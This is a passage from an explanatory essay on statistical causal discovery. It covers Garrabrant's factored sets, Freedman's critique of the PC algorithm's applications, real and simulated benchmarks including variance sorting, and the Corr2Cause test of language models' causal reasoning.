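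Interventions can select one set of variables only if we already have some reason to think that certain actions affect one thing at a time. We have such a reason for particles in different places. Changing C alone would take simultaneous, coordinated pushes in two places, and Spirtes points out that no reliable mechanism could coordinate them without a signal faster than light. But he doesn't think this argument generalises. Inflation and national income don't occupy separate regions of space, and neither do two personality traits. We also don't usually know which variable a new law or drug acts on. One drug might lower only LDL, while another might change total cholesterol and leave the difference between LDL and HDL the same.

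Simplicity favours the positions over C and D, since they need no arrows and no unexplained correlation. But if the positions are normal, their sum and difference are also independent, so that recoding is just as simple. Spirtes notes that any linear system with normal noise has infinitely many recodings into independent, causally unconnected variables. If we take all of them seriously, a correlation between two variables in such a system is no evidence about causes. Woodward argues that some choices of variables are nonetheless better for causal analysis, and he defends several criteria for making them, within an approach based on interventions. These criteria can guide a researcher, but they go beyond what is in the data.

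### Treating every function of the data as a variable

Scott Garrabrant, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, tried to avoid having to choose the variables in advance. In *Temporal Inference with Finite Factored Sets*, Garrabrant (2021) argues that Pearl's method infers the order of events from the statistics together with a prior decision about how to divide the world into variables. He instead starts with a finite set of possible outcomes and their probabilities, and counts every way of sorting the outcomes into groups as a variable.

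Rain and the wet lawn have four possible joint outcomes, and there are 15 ways to sort them. We can sort them by whether it rained, by whether the lawn is wet, or by whether there is a mismatch, meaning that it rained and the lawn is dry, or it didn't rain and the lawn is wet. The mismatch is the "exclusive or" of the other two variables. In the earlier numbers, it occurs on 0.03/0.3 = 10% of rainy nights and 0.07/0.7 = 10% of dry ones, so it is independent of rain. It is not independent of whether the lawn is wet, since it occurs on 21% of mornings when the lawn is wet and 5% of those when it is dry.

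A factored set describes the outcomes as combinations of independent factors, much as the squares of a chessboard are combinations of a row and a column. The history of a variable is the smallest set of factors that determines its value. If two variables have no factor in common, they are independent. X comes before Y if Y's history contains all of X's factors and at least one more. From the independence of rain and the mismatch, Garrabrant's proof shows that rain comes before the wet lawn:

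1. Anyone who knows whether the lawn is wet and whether there was a mismatch can work out whether it rained. So each factor of rain belongs to the history of the lawn or of the mismatch.
2. Rain and the mismatch are independent, so they share no factors. All of rain's factors must therefore belong to the history of the lawn.
3. The same argument with rain and the mismatch swapped shows that all the mismatch's factors belong to the history of the lawn too.
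4. The mismatch varies, so it has at least one factor, and rain doesn't share it. The lawn's history therefore contains all of rain's factors and at least one more.

The conclusion holds for every factored set that fits these facts, including those with unobserved details. This is surprising because the causal graphs Rain → Wet and Wet → Rain fit the same four probabilities equally well. With a third variable that depends only on the lawn, such as falls, Garrabrant's reasoning can order all three, whereas PC would return two undirected edges.

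### The assumption that replaces faithfulness

Step 2 infers that two variables share no factors because they are independent in the data. Garrabrant proves that two variables share no factors exactly when they are independent for every choice of the factors' probabilities. But under particular probabilities, variables that share factors can be independent by coincidence. The inference therefore needs an assumption analogous to faithfulness, that the data contain no independences beyond those the factors force. In *Factored space models*, Garrabrant, Wache and colleagues (2024) call a model that meets this condition a perfect map.

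Faithfulness concerns only the variables on the researcher's list, while Garrabrant's version covers every function of them. Three yes-or-no variables have eight possible joint outcomes, which can be grouped in 4,140 ways, and each grouping adds opportunities for a coincidental independence.

Suppose that in the lawn example the truth is Wet → Rain. Then rain and the mismatch are independent only by coincidence. If the chance of rain after a wet lawn were 0.85 instead of 0.79, the mismatch would occur on 9.4% of rainy nights and 7.5% of dry ones. Garrabrant's assumption rules out this coincidence, and therefore rules out Wet → Rain.

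But the independence is also a coincidence under Rain → Wet, unless a single mechanism reverses the lawn's state equally often on rainy and dry nights. Dew wets lawns on dry nights and trees shelter them on rainy ones, and there is no reason for the two to happen at the same rate. If dew wet the lawn on 12% of dry nights instead of 10%, the independence would fail and the argument would give no order at all, though a test on 1,000 nights would usually miss the difference. The argument is much more convincing for a noisy telephone line that flips one bit in ten, whether the sender transmits a 0 or a 1. There the error is a separate source of randomness, and the method correctly places the message sent before the message received. It infers the direction from the independence of the noise, as the methods based on structural equations did.

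Garrabrant's method fails even on the telephone line if the sender transmits zeros and ones equally often. The errors are then independent of both the sent and the received bit, so the same proof places each bit before the other, and no factored set fits. The same happens with any two yes-or-no variables that each have a probability of one half. For example, a researcher who records whether people have above-median incomes and above-median rents will always find this pattern, whatever the causes. This violation is at least detectable, like that of the two coins and the bell. But it also shows that the method still depends on how the researcher recorded the data, because the exact incomes and rents need not show the pattern.

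### What "before" means

Garrabrant's order is a weaker claim than an arrow in a causal graph. If an earlier weather front always brings rain, and the front rather than the rain wets the lawn, then rain and the front carry the same information. They therefore have the same history, and rain still comes before the wet lawn, yet making it rain would not wet the lawn. Garrabrant defines the order in terms of sources of randomness, without reference to interventions. A causal graph that also included the mismatch would support much the same conclusion. The independences would make the lawn a collider between rain and the mismatch, so FCI would rule out the lawn as a cause of rain but would not determine whether rain wets the lawn or a hidden cause affects both.

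Interventions on variables constructed from other variables may not be well defined. Spirtes considers two independent yes-or-no variables and a third that records whether they differ. Setting the third could mean changing the first and keeping the second, or changing the second and keeping the first. Because the example is symmetrical, neither reading is more natural.

Factored sets handle variables that determine one another better than causal graphs do. In the cholesterol case where only the total affects heart disease, heart disease is independent of the two components given the total, and independent of the total given the components. Garrabrant and colleagues prove, using an average instead of a total, that no causal graph can be faithful to this pattern, because d-separation would then imply that heart disease is unrelated to all three variables. They also show how to convert any causal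 graph into a factored set that preserves its independences. In that factored set, one of the graph's variables is before another exactly when it is an ancestor of the other in the graph.

Garrabrant also hopes that the order will show which concepts are more basic. He imagines a symbol that is 0 or 1 and, independently, blue or green. It could also be described by its number and whether it is "grue", meaning a green 0 or a blue 1. If blue and green are not equally likely, and neither are 0 and 1, the method places both colour and number before grue. This gives a reason within the data to treat colour and number as the more natural variables. If all the probabilities are one half, the method cannot distinguish colour from grue because the data are symmetrical.

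The theory is not yet a practical alternative to PC. Both papers assume a finite number of outcomes, so the theory covers continuous variables such as blood pressure only if they are divided into categories. Garrabrant's 2021 paper also left open whether any algorithm can always decide if a list of independences implies a given order.

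## How well do the methods do when the true graph is known?

A method that is correct in theory can still do badly on real data that violate its assumptions. The most direct check is to run it on a system whose causes are known and count the mistakes. Such systems are scarce, which is one reason critics and defenders argued for years over the first real applications without settling much.

### The first applications

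In *Causation, Prediction, and Search*, Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines illustrated their algorithms with simulated and real data. In a 1996 review of the book, reprinted as *The Grand Leap* (2009), the philosopher Paul Humphreys and the statistician David Freedman objected to the claim that the algorithms can infer causation from association almost automatically, without knowledge of the subject. They concluded that the algorithms' advocates "have no real success stories to report".

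Freedman had been attacking causal models in the social sciences since the 1980s. Pearl, who exchanged more than 200 emails with him, recalls on Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2015) that the researchers who used these models couldn't defend them effectively, because they were as confused as the statisticians about what the models meant.

In *From Association to Causation via Regression*, Freedman (1997) argues in detail against the examples and reruns two of them with the TETRAD program. The first used data on 1,766 women with at least one child to find what determines a woman's age when she has her first. The PC algorithm found six direct causes, including education, smoking before the age of 16 and growing up in a broken family. By Freedman's estimates from the figures in the book, early smokers had their first child 2.14 years later than otherwise similar women, and women from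 broken families 1.89 years later. He would have expected both groups to have children earlier.

Part of the explanation is that Spirtes and colleagues mistakenly reversed some of the signs when they prepared the data. After correction, early smokers had their first child 0.89 years earlier, but the effect of a broken family still had the wrong sign. The book printed only the graph, which doesn't show the signs of effects, so readers couldn't have spotted the error from it.

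Freedman also examined the rest of the graph, which the book had left out and in which race and religion cause the region where a woman grew up. These variables are correlated, but a common cause, such as where her grandparents lived, seems a more likely explanation. Freedman had run the program on the assumption that there were no hidden common causes, because its output was uninformative otherwise. He had also given it less information about time order than Spirtes and colleagues had, so some of the odd arrows he found might not have appeared in their run. That difference does not affect the arrows from race and religion to region, since all three variables belong to a woman's background.

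### A test with a known answer

The second example comes closer to a real test, because the true formula is known. The Armed Forces Qualification Test, which the American military gives to recruits, is a weighted sum of scores on certain subtests. Until 1989 it was half the score for numerical operations, plus the scores for arithmetical reasoning, word knowledge and paragraph comprehension. Spirtes and colleagues ran PC on the overall score and seven subtest scores for 6,224 people. Only three of the seven subtests are in the formula, and the data did not include the fourth subtest in the formula, paragraph comprehension.

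| Subtest | True weight | Freedman's regression coefficient | PC's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Numerical operations | 0.5 | 0.24 | component |
| Word knowledge | 1 | 1.17 | component |
| Arithmetical reasoning | 1 | 1.03 | component |
| Mathematical knowledge | 0 | −0.24 | not a component |
| Electronics information | 0 | −0.03 (could be chance) | not a component |
| Mechanical comprehension | 0 | 0.03 (could be chance) | not a component |
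| General science | 0 | −0.13 | not a component |

PC classified all seven subtests correctly. Spirtes and colleagues had reported that ordinary regression fails here because it gives every subtest a significant coefficient. Freedman found that two of the seven coefficients were at chance level and two others were negative. Since test designers avoid subtests where a higher score counts against the candidate, he argued that any sensible analyst would have picked the same three subtests as PC.

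That is a fair reply to the claim about regression, but it relies on knowing how people design tests. A mechanical rule that kept every significant coefficient would have wrongly included mathematical knowledge and general science.

PC also needed outside knowledge. Unless the researcher specified that the overall score doesn't cause the subtests, TETRAD's output showed that it does. Even with that information, the arrows among the subtests were strange. Numerical operations appeared to cause arithmetical reasoning, and four subtests formed a loop, from mechanical comprehension through arithmetical reasoning, word knowledge and general science back to mechanical comprehension, although the algorithm assumes that there are no loops. The output did indicate hidden common causes, as expected, since general ability presumably affects every subtest. PC gave the correct answer to the one question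 it was used to answer, but anyone who had read the rest of its graph as causal would have been badly misled.

### Seventy-two countries

In the third example, two sociologists had used data on 72 countries to argue that foreign investment leads governments to exclude citizens from politics. Their regression controlled for energy development and civil liberties. Spirtes and colleagues replied that the correlation between foreign investment and political exclusion without these controls, −0.175, could be due to chance. If the true correlation is zero, faithfulness rules out an arrow between the two, and the apparent effect comes from controlling for the wrong variables.

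Freedman objects that the data can't show that the correlation is zero. With 72 observations, a 5% test treats any sample correlation below about 0.23 in absolute value as zero, and a sample value of −0.175 is compatible with any true correlation between about −0.39 and 0.06. The sociologists' model violates faithfulness if the true correlation is exactly zero, but if it is 0.00001, the model is faithful and the objection to it fails.

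In practice, a method has to treat correlations below some threshold as zero. This is reasonable for a large sample but not for 72 countries, for reasons that Robins and colleagues later made precise. Freedman didn't defend the sociologists either. He thought their measurements were poor and that they had omitted very many variables.

### The replies

*Reply to Humphreys and Freedman's review of causation, prediction, and search* (Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines, 1997) appeared in the British Journal for the Philosophy of Science, as did another response to the review, *In search of the philosopher's stone*, by two computer scientists at Monash University (Korb and Wallace, 1997). Humphreys and Freedman wrote in 1999 that neither response had changed their minds. They still thought that claims to have a rigorous engine for inferring causes were premature at best, that the theorems had no implications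 for samples of any realistic size, and that the examples were signs of failure.

Scheines also wrote a separate reply to Freedman. According to its abstract on PhilArchive, the book worked out when data cannot distinguish causal models, and gave algorithms, proved correct under clearly stated assumptions, that return a class of models from a sample and optional background knowledge. This defends the mathematics well, but Freedman accepted that the algorithms can infer causation from association if the arrows represent causes and the data identify the graph. He disputed whether anyone had reason to believe those premises.

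The book's wording is easier to criticize than Scheines's summary. Freedman quotes a passage from the book saying that, if the right variables have been measured, a researcher can apply PC or a similar algorithm and "no extra theory is required". The test-score example doesn't support that claim, because the algorithm got the direction of causation wrong without a hint.

The two sides also disagreed about how well the methods had performed. *What Went Wrong?*, a paper that uses causal graphs to criticise the statistics of *The Bell Curve*, says that the results of the new methods have been good, perhaps surprisingly good, and that independent evidence has confirmed a number of their causal predictions. It describes the reception by statisticians and philosophers as mostly "hostile muddle or worse". A later survey by Spirtes, Glymour and colleagues concentrates on examples that they, their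 students and their collaborators analysed. Confirmed predictions are better evidence than simulations, but examples that the developers chose themselves can't show how often the methods fail.

Pearl took a middle position in a comment that Freedman printed. He agreed that searching for models by correlation gives only limited guarantees, but thought it had potential if researchers followed a system over time under slightly varying conditions. Accidental independences should then disappear, as in his defence of stability. He admitted that in real studies it may be hard to vary the strengths of the causal effects without changing the structure.

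Freedman preferred to collect different data. He noted that Spirtes, Glymour and Scheines used smoking as their book's running example but never ran their algorithms on the smoking data. Ronald Fisher had suggested that a gene might make people both smoke and fall ill. Epidemiologists tested this by studying pairs of twins, since a shared gene can't explain why the twin who smokes dies earlier than the twin who doesn't. Freedman considered the figures for lung cancer suggestive but small, but he thought those for heart disease and total mortality made Fisher's hypothesis untenable.

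### Cells, genes and wind tunnels

In the best-known test on real data, in 2005, Karen Sachs and colleagues measured 11 signalling molecules in thousands of individual human immune cells, some of which they had treated with chemicals that activate or inhibit a particular molecule. From this mix of observational and interventional data, their program recovered most of the connections that biologists already accepted and predicted new ones, which the team checked by experiment. This is a stronger result than anything in the 1993 book, though it doesn't show what an algorithm could have done without the interventions.

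Other researchers then adopted the data as a standard test, but the reference graph is a consensus drawn from published studies and may not be right for these particular cells. Different papers also use different versions of it. Signalling pathways contain feedback loops, which an acyclic causal graph can't represent, and a chemical meant to act on one molecule may also affect others. One common version of the reference graph has 17 arrows, so an empty graph would have only 17 errors, and a method that makes 15 does little better.

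Biologists can now switch off thousands of genes one at a time and measure the effects in single cells. CausalBench, a benchmark by Mathieu Chevalley and colleagues, uses such data from more than 200,000 cells. Nobody knows the true graph, so CausalBench scores a method partly by whether switching off a gene changes the genes that the method places downstream. This checks the direction of an effect but not whether the effect is direct. In the original comparison, methods that used the interventions did no better than methods that ignored them, although they should do better in theory and do so in simulations.

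Juan Gamella and colleagues (2025) avoided the problem of the reference graph by building two computer-controlled devices, a small wind tunnel and a light tunnel. A program sets some of the variables, such as the power of a fan or the brightness of a lamp, and sensors record others. The physics is well understood, and the builders can confirm an arrow by setting one variable at random and observing the rest. Mistakes in such a test can therefore be attributed to the method or its assumptions rather than to an unreliable reference graph. However, the devices lack complications found in studies of people, such as hidden motivation, volunteers who drop out and ambiguous variables like total cholesterol. A method that fails on the devices is unlikely to work elsewhere, but it may not work on income and health data even if it does well on them.

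### Sorting by variance

Real systems with known causes are rare, so most researchers compare methods on simulated data. Freedman had already criticized this practice, pointing out that the algorithms did very well in the book's simulations, but the program that generated the data had the assumptions built in. In 2021, Alexander Reisach and colleagues found a subtler problem. Simulated data often contain unintended patterns that reveal the causal order.

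A typical simulation draws each coefficient at random between 0.5 and 2 in size, with either sign, and gives every noise term a variance of 1. Each variable then receives the variance of its parents, multiplied by the square of the coefficient, and adds its own noise. The squared coefficient averages 1.75, so in a chain the expected variance is 1 for the first variable, 2.75 for the second, 5.8 for the third and about 358 for the tenth. A researcher can therefore get the causal order nearly right by sorting the variables by variance, and then only needs to regress each variable on the ones before it to find the arrows.

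Some sophisticated methods benefit from this, though they weren't designed to. NOTEARS, from 2018, turns the rule against loops into a smooth equation, so that a computer can adjust all the coefficients at once instead of comparing graphs one by one. It looks for the graph that leaves the least variance unexplained. In the earlier example of Y = X + E, where X and E each have a variance of 1, the true graph leaves a total of 2 unexplained and the reversed graph 2.5, so the method picks the right direction. If we rescale both variables to a variance of 1, each graph leaves 1.5, and the method has no basis for choosing between them.

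In *The Robustness of Differentiable Causal Discovery in Misspecified Scenarios*, Yi, He and colleagues (2025) ran over 70,000 experiments with 12 algorithms on more than 2,400 simulated data sets. They violated the algorithms' assumptions in eight ways, including hidden common causes, measurement error and unfaithful distributions. Methods that adjust all the coefficients at once, like NOTEARS, held up well in the commonly used scenarios, except when the researchers rescaled the variables.

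That exception matters because rescaling changes the variables' units but not the causal graph. The robustness elsewhere is less impressive if it comes from the same clue, which hidden causes and noisy measurements need not remove. The missing-data scenario, one of the eight, could hardly have hurt any method. Yi and colleagues deleted values completely at random, discarded every incomplete record and kept the sample size the same, which leaves an ordinary random sample from the original distribution.

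Rescaled data can still contain clues to the causal order. In the chain above, a tenth variable has a variance of 358, and all but 1 of that comes from its parent, so the other variables explain at least 99.7% of its variation. With a typical coefficient, they explain only about 64% of the first variable's variation. These percentages don't depend on units, and Reisach and colleagues showed in a second paper in 2023 that sorting by them can recover much of the causal order from rescaled data.

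### A winner that depends on the graph

Kugler and colleagues designed their 2026 experiments to show how much other choices in a simulation's design can affect the results. They compared three methods. FLOP searches for the graph with the best BIC score but aims to recover only the true graph's equivalence class, so they counted a random member of the class it found as its answer. DirectLiNGAM aims to recover the whole graph and needs non-normal noise. VarSortRegress sorts the variables by variance and then runs regressions. They measured error as the number of arrow additions, deletions and reversals needed to reach the true graph.

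The first experiment used 1,000 observations from random graphs with 50 variables and an average of four parents for each. The noise was more sharply peaked than a normal distribution, so DirectLiNGAM's assumptions held. In theory it could identify every arrow, while FLOP could identify only the graph's equivalence class. FLOP was still more accurate, because random graphs of this kind mostly belong to small equivalence classes, and choosing a graph at random from such a class gets few arrows wrong. DirectLiNGAM made larger errors in estimating the graph from a finite sample.

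Kugler and colleagues then changed only the true graph, making it a chain without colliders. FLOP never made more than 49 errors, the number of arrows in a chain of 50 variables, which suggests that it found the links but guessed their directions. If the true chain runs from one end to the other, a random member of its equivalence class has 24.5 arrows pointing the wrong way on average. DirectLiNGAM, which could use the shape of the noise to find the direction, did better.

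They went on to change one condition at a time. The table shows what happened to each method.

| Change | FLOP | DirectLiNGAM | VarSortRegress |
|---|---|---|---|
| More arrows in random graphs | gets rapidly worse | fairly stable | fairly stable |
| Noise closer to normal | stable | fails | stable |
| Larger coefficients in chains | stable | stable | improves |

In the dense graphs of the first row, the graph with the best BIC score was no longer the true one, so a better search than FLOP's would not have helped. Kugler and colleagues attribute this to failures of strong faithfulness. Variables with many parents tend to have smaller partial correlations, which can't be distinguished from zero with a sample of 1,000. Uhler and colleagues had predicted this difficulty from geometry in 2013. In 2025, Olko and colleagues found the same trend in nonlinear systems.

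DirectLiNGAM's decline in the second row is expected, but Kugler and colleagues know of no theory that predicts how far from normal the noise must be for the method to work at a given sample size. A researcher with 1,000 observations and slightly peaked noise therefore can't look up whether to trust the method.

### Every benchmark makes assumptions

The rule for counting errors can change how methods rank. Yi and colleagues assume that every line a method like PC leaves undecided points the right way. On a chain of 50 variables, the correct equivalence class would score no errors by their rule, but a graph drawn at random from that class would score 24.5 on average. Both ways of scoring are reasonable, since the first measures whether the method found everything that independences can show, and the second measures how well it would serve someone who needs a single graph.

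Counting arrows also gives very different failures the same score. A method that found every link in the chain but reversed every arrow would make 49 errors, and so would a method that returned no links at all. Kugler and colleagues therefore also report the number of pairs of variables for which the learned graph would lead a researcher to control for the wrong variables when estimating the effect of one on the other.

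Kugler and colleagues argue from these results that no benchmark is neutral, because the choice of graphs, coefficients, noise and sample sizes determines which assumptions hold and therefore which methods do best. Some recent benchmarks try to remove the clue that variances give about causal order by rescaling each variable as they generate it. According to Kugler and colleagues, this confines the coefficients to a smaller region, where more models lie close to violating faithfulness. The rescaling therefore takes an advantage away from methods that exploit the variances, but it puts methods that rely on faithfulness at a disadvantage. They conjecture that no design can avoid such trade-offs.

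Kugler and colleagues also question whether the clues are always artefacts. A researcher could openly assume that variance grows along the causal order, just as others assume equal noise variances, and some evidence suggests that a few real data sets show this pattern. Or the researcher could assume that the equivalence class has only one member, which is nearly true of the random graphs that benchmarks commonly use. Kugler and colleagues see no principled reason for the field to accept the assumption of non-normal noise but dismiss these two. Their point is strongest where the variables share a natural unit, because a change of units can reorder the variances but can't alter the shape of the noise.

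They recommend varying each condition gradually until a method fails, and publishing the point at which it fails. This would help a practitioner more than a single ranking, because someone who knows that a system is dense, or that its noise is close to normal, could at least rule out some methods.

### Language models and stated correlations

Corr2Cause, a test that Zhijing Jin and colleagues published in 2023, uses no data. A language model is given a list of which variables correlate and which are independent, perhaps that A and B each correlate with C but are independent of each other, and must judge whether a causal claim follows. PC does this collider reasoning mechanically. The 17 models in the original study scored close to chance. Training on examples helped, but the gains did not carry over when the wording or the names of the variables changed. In 2025 Kacper Kadziolka and Saber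 Salehkaleybar found that models trained to reason at length before answering did much better, and that splitting the problem into PC-like steps helped further. Because the questions state every independence correctly and assume faithfulness, even a perfect score would show only that a model can follow the logic, not that it can deal with small samples, hidden causes or badly chosen variables.
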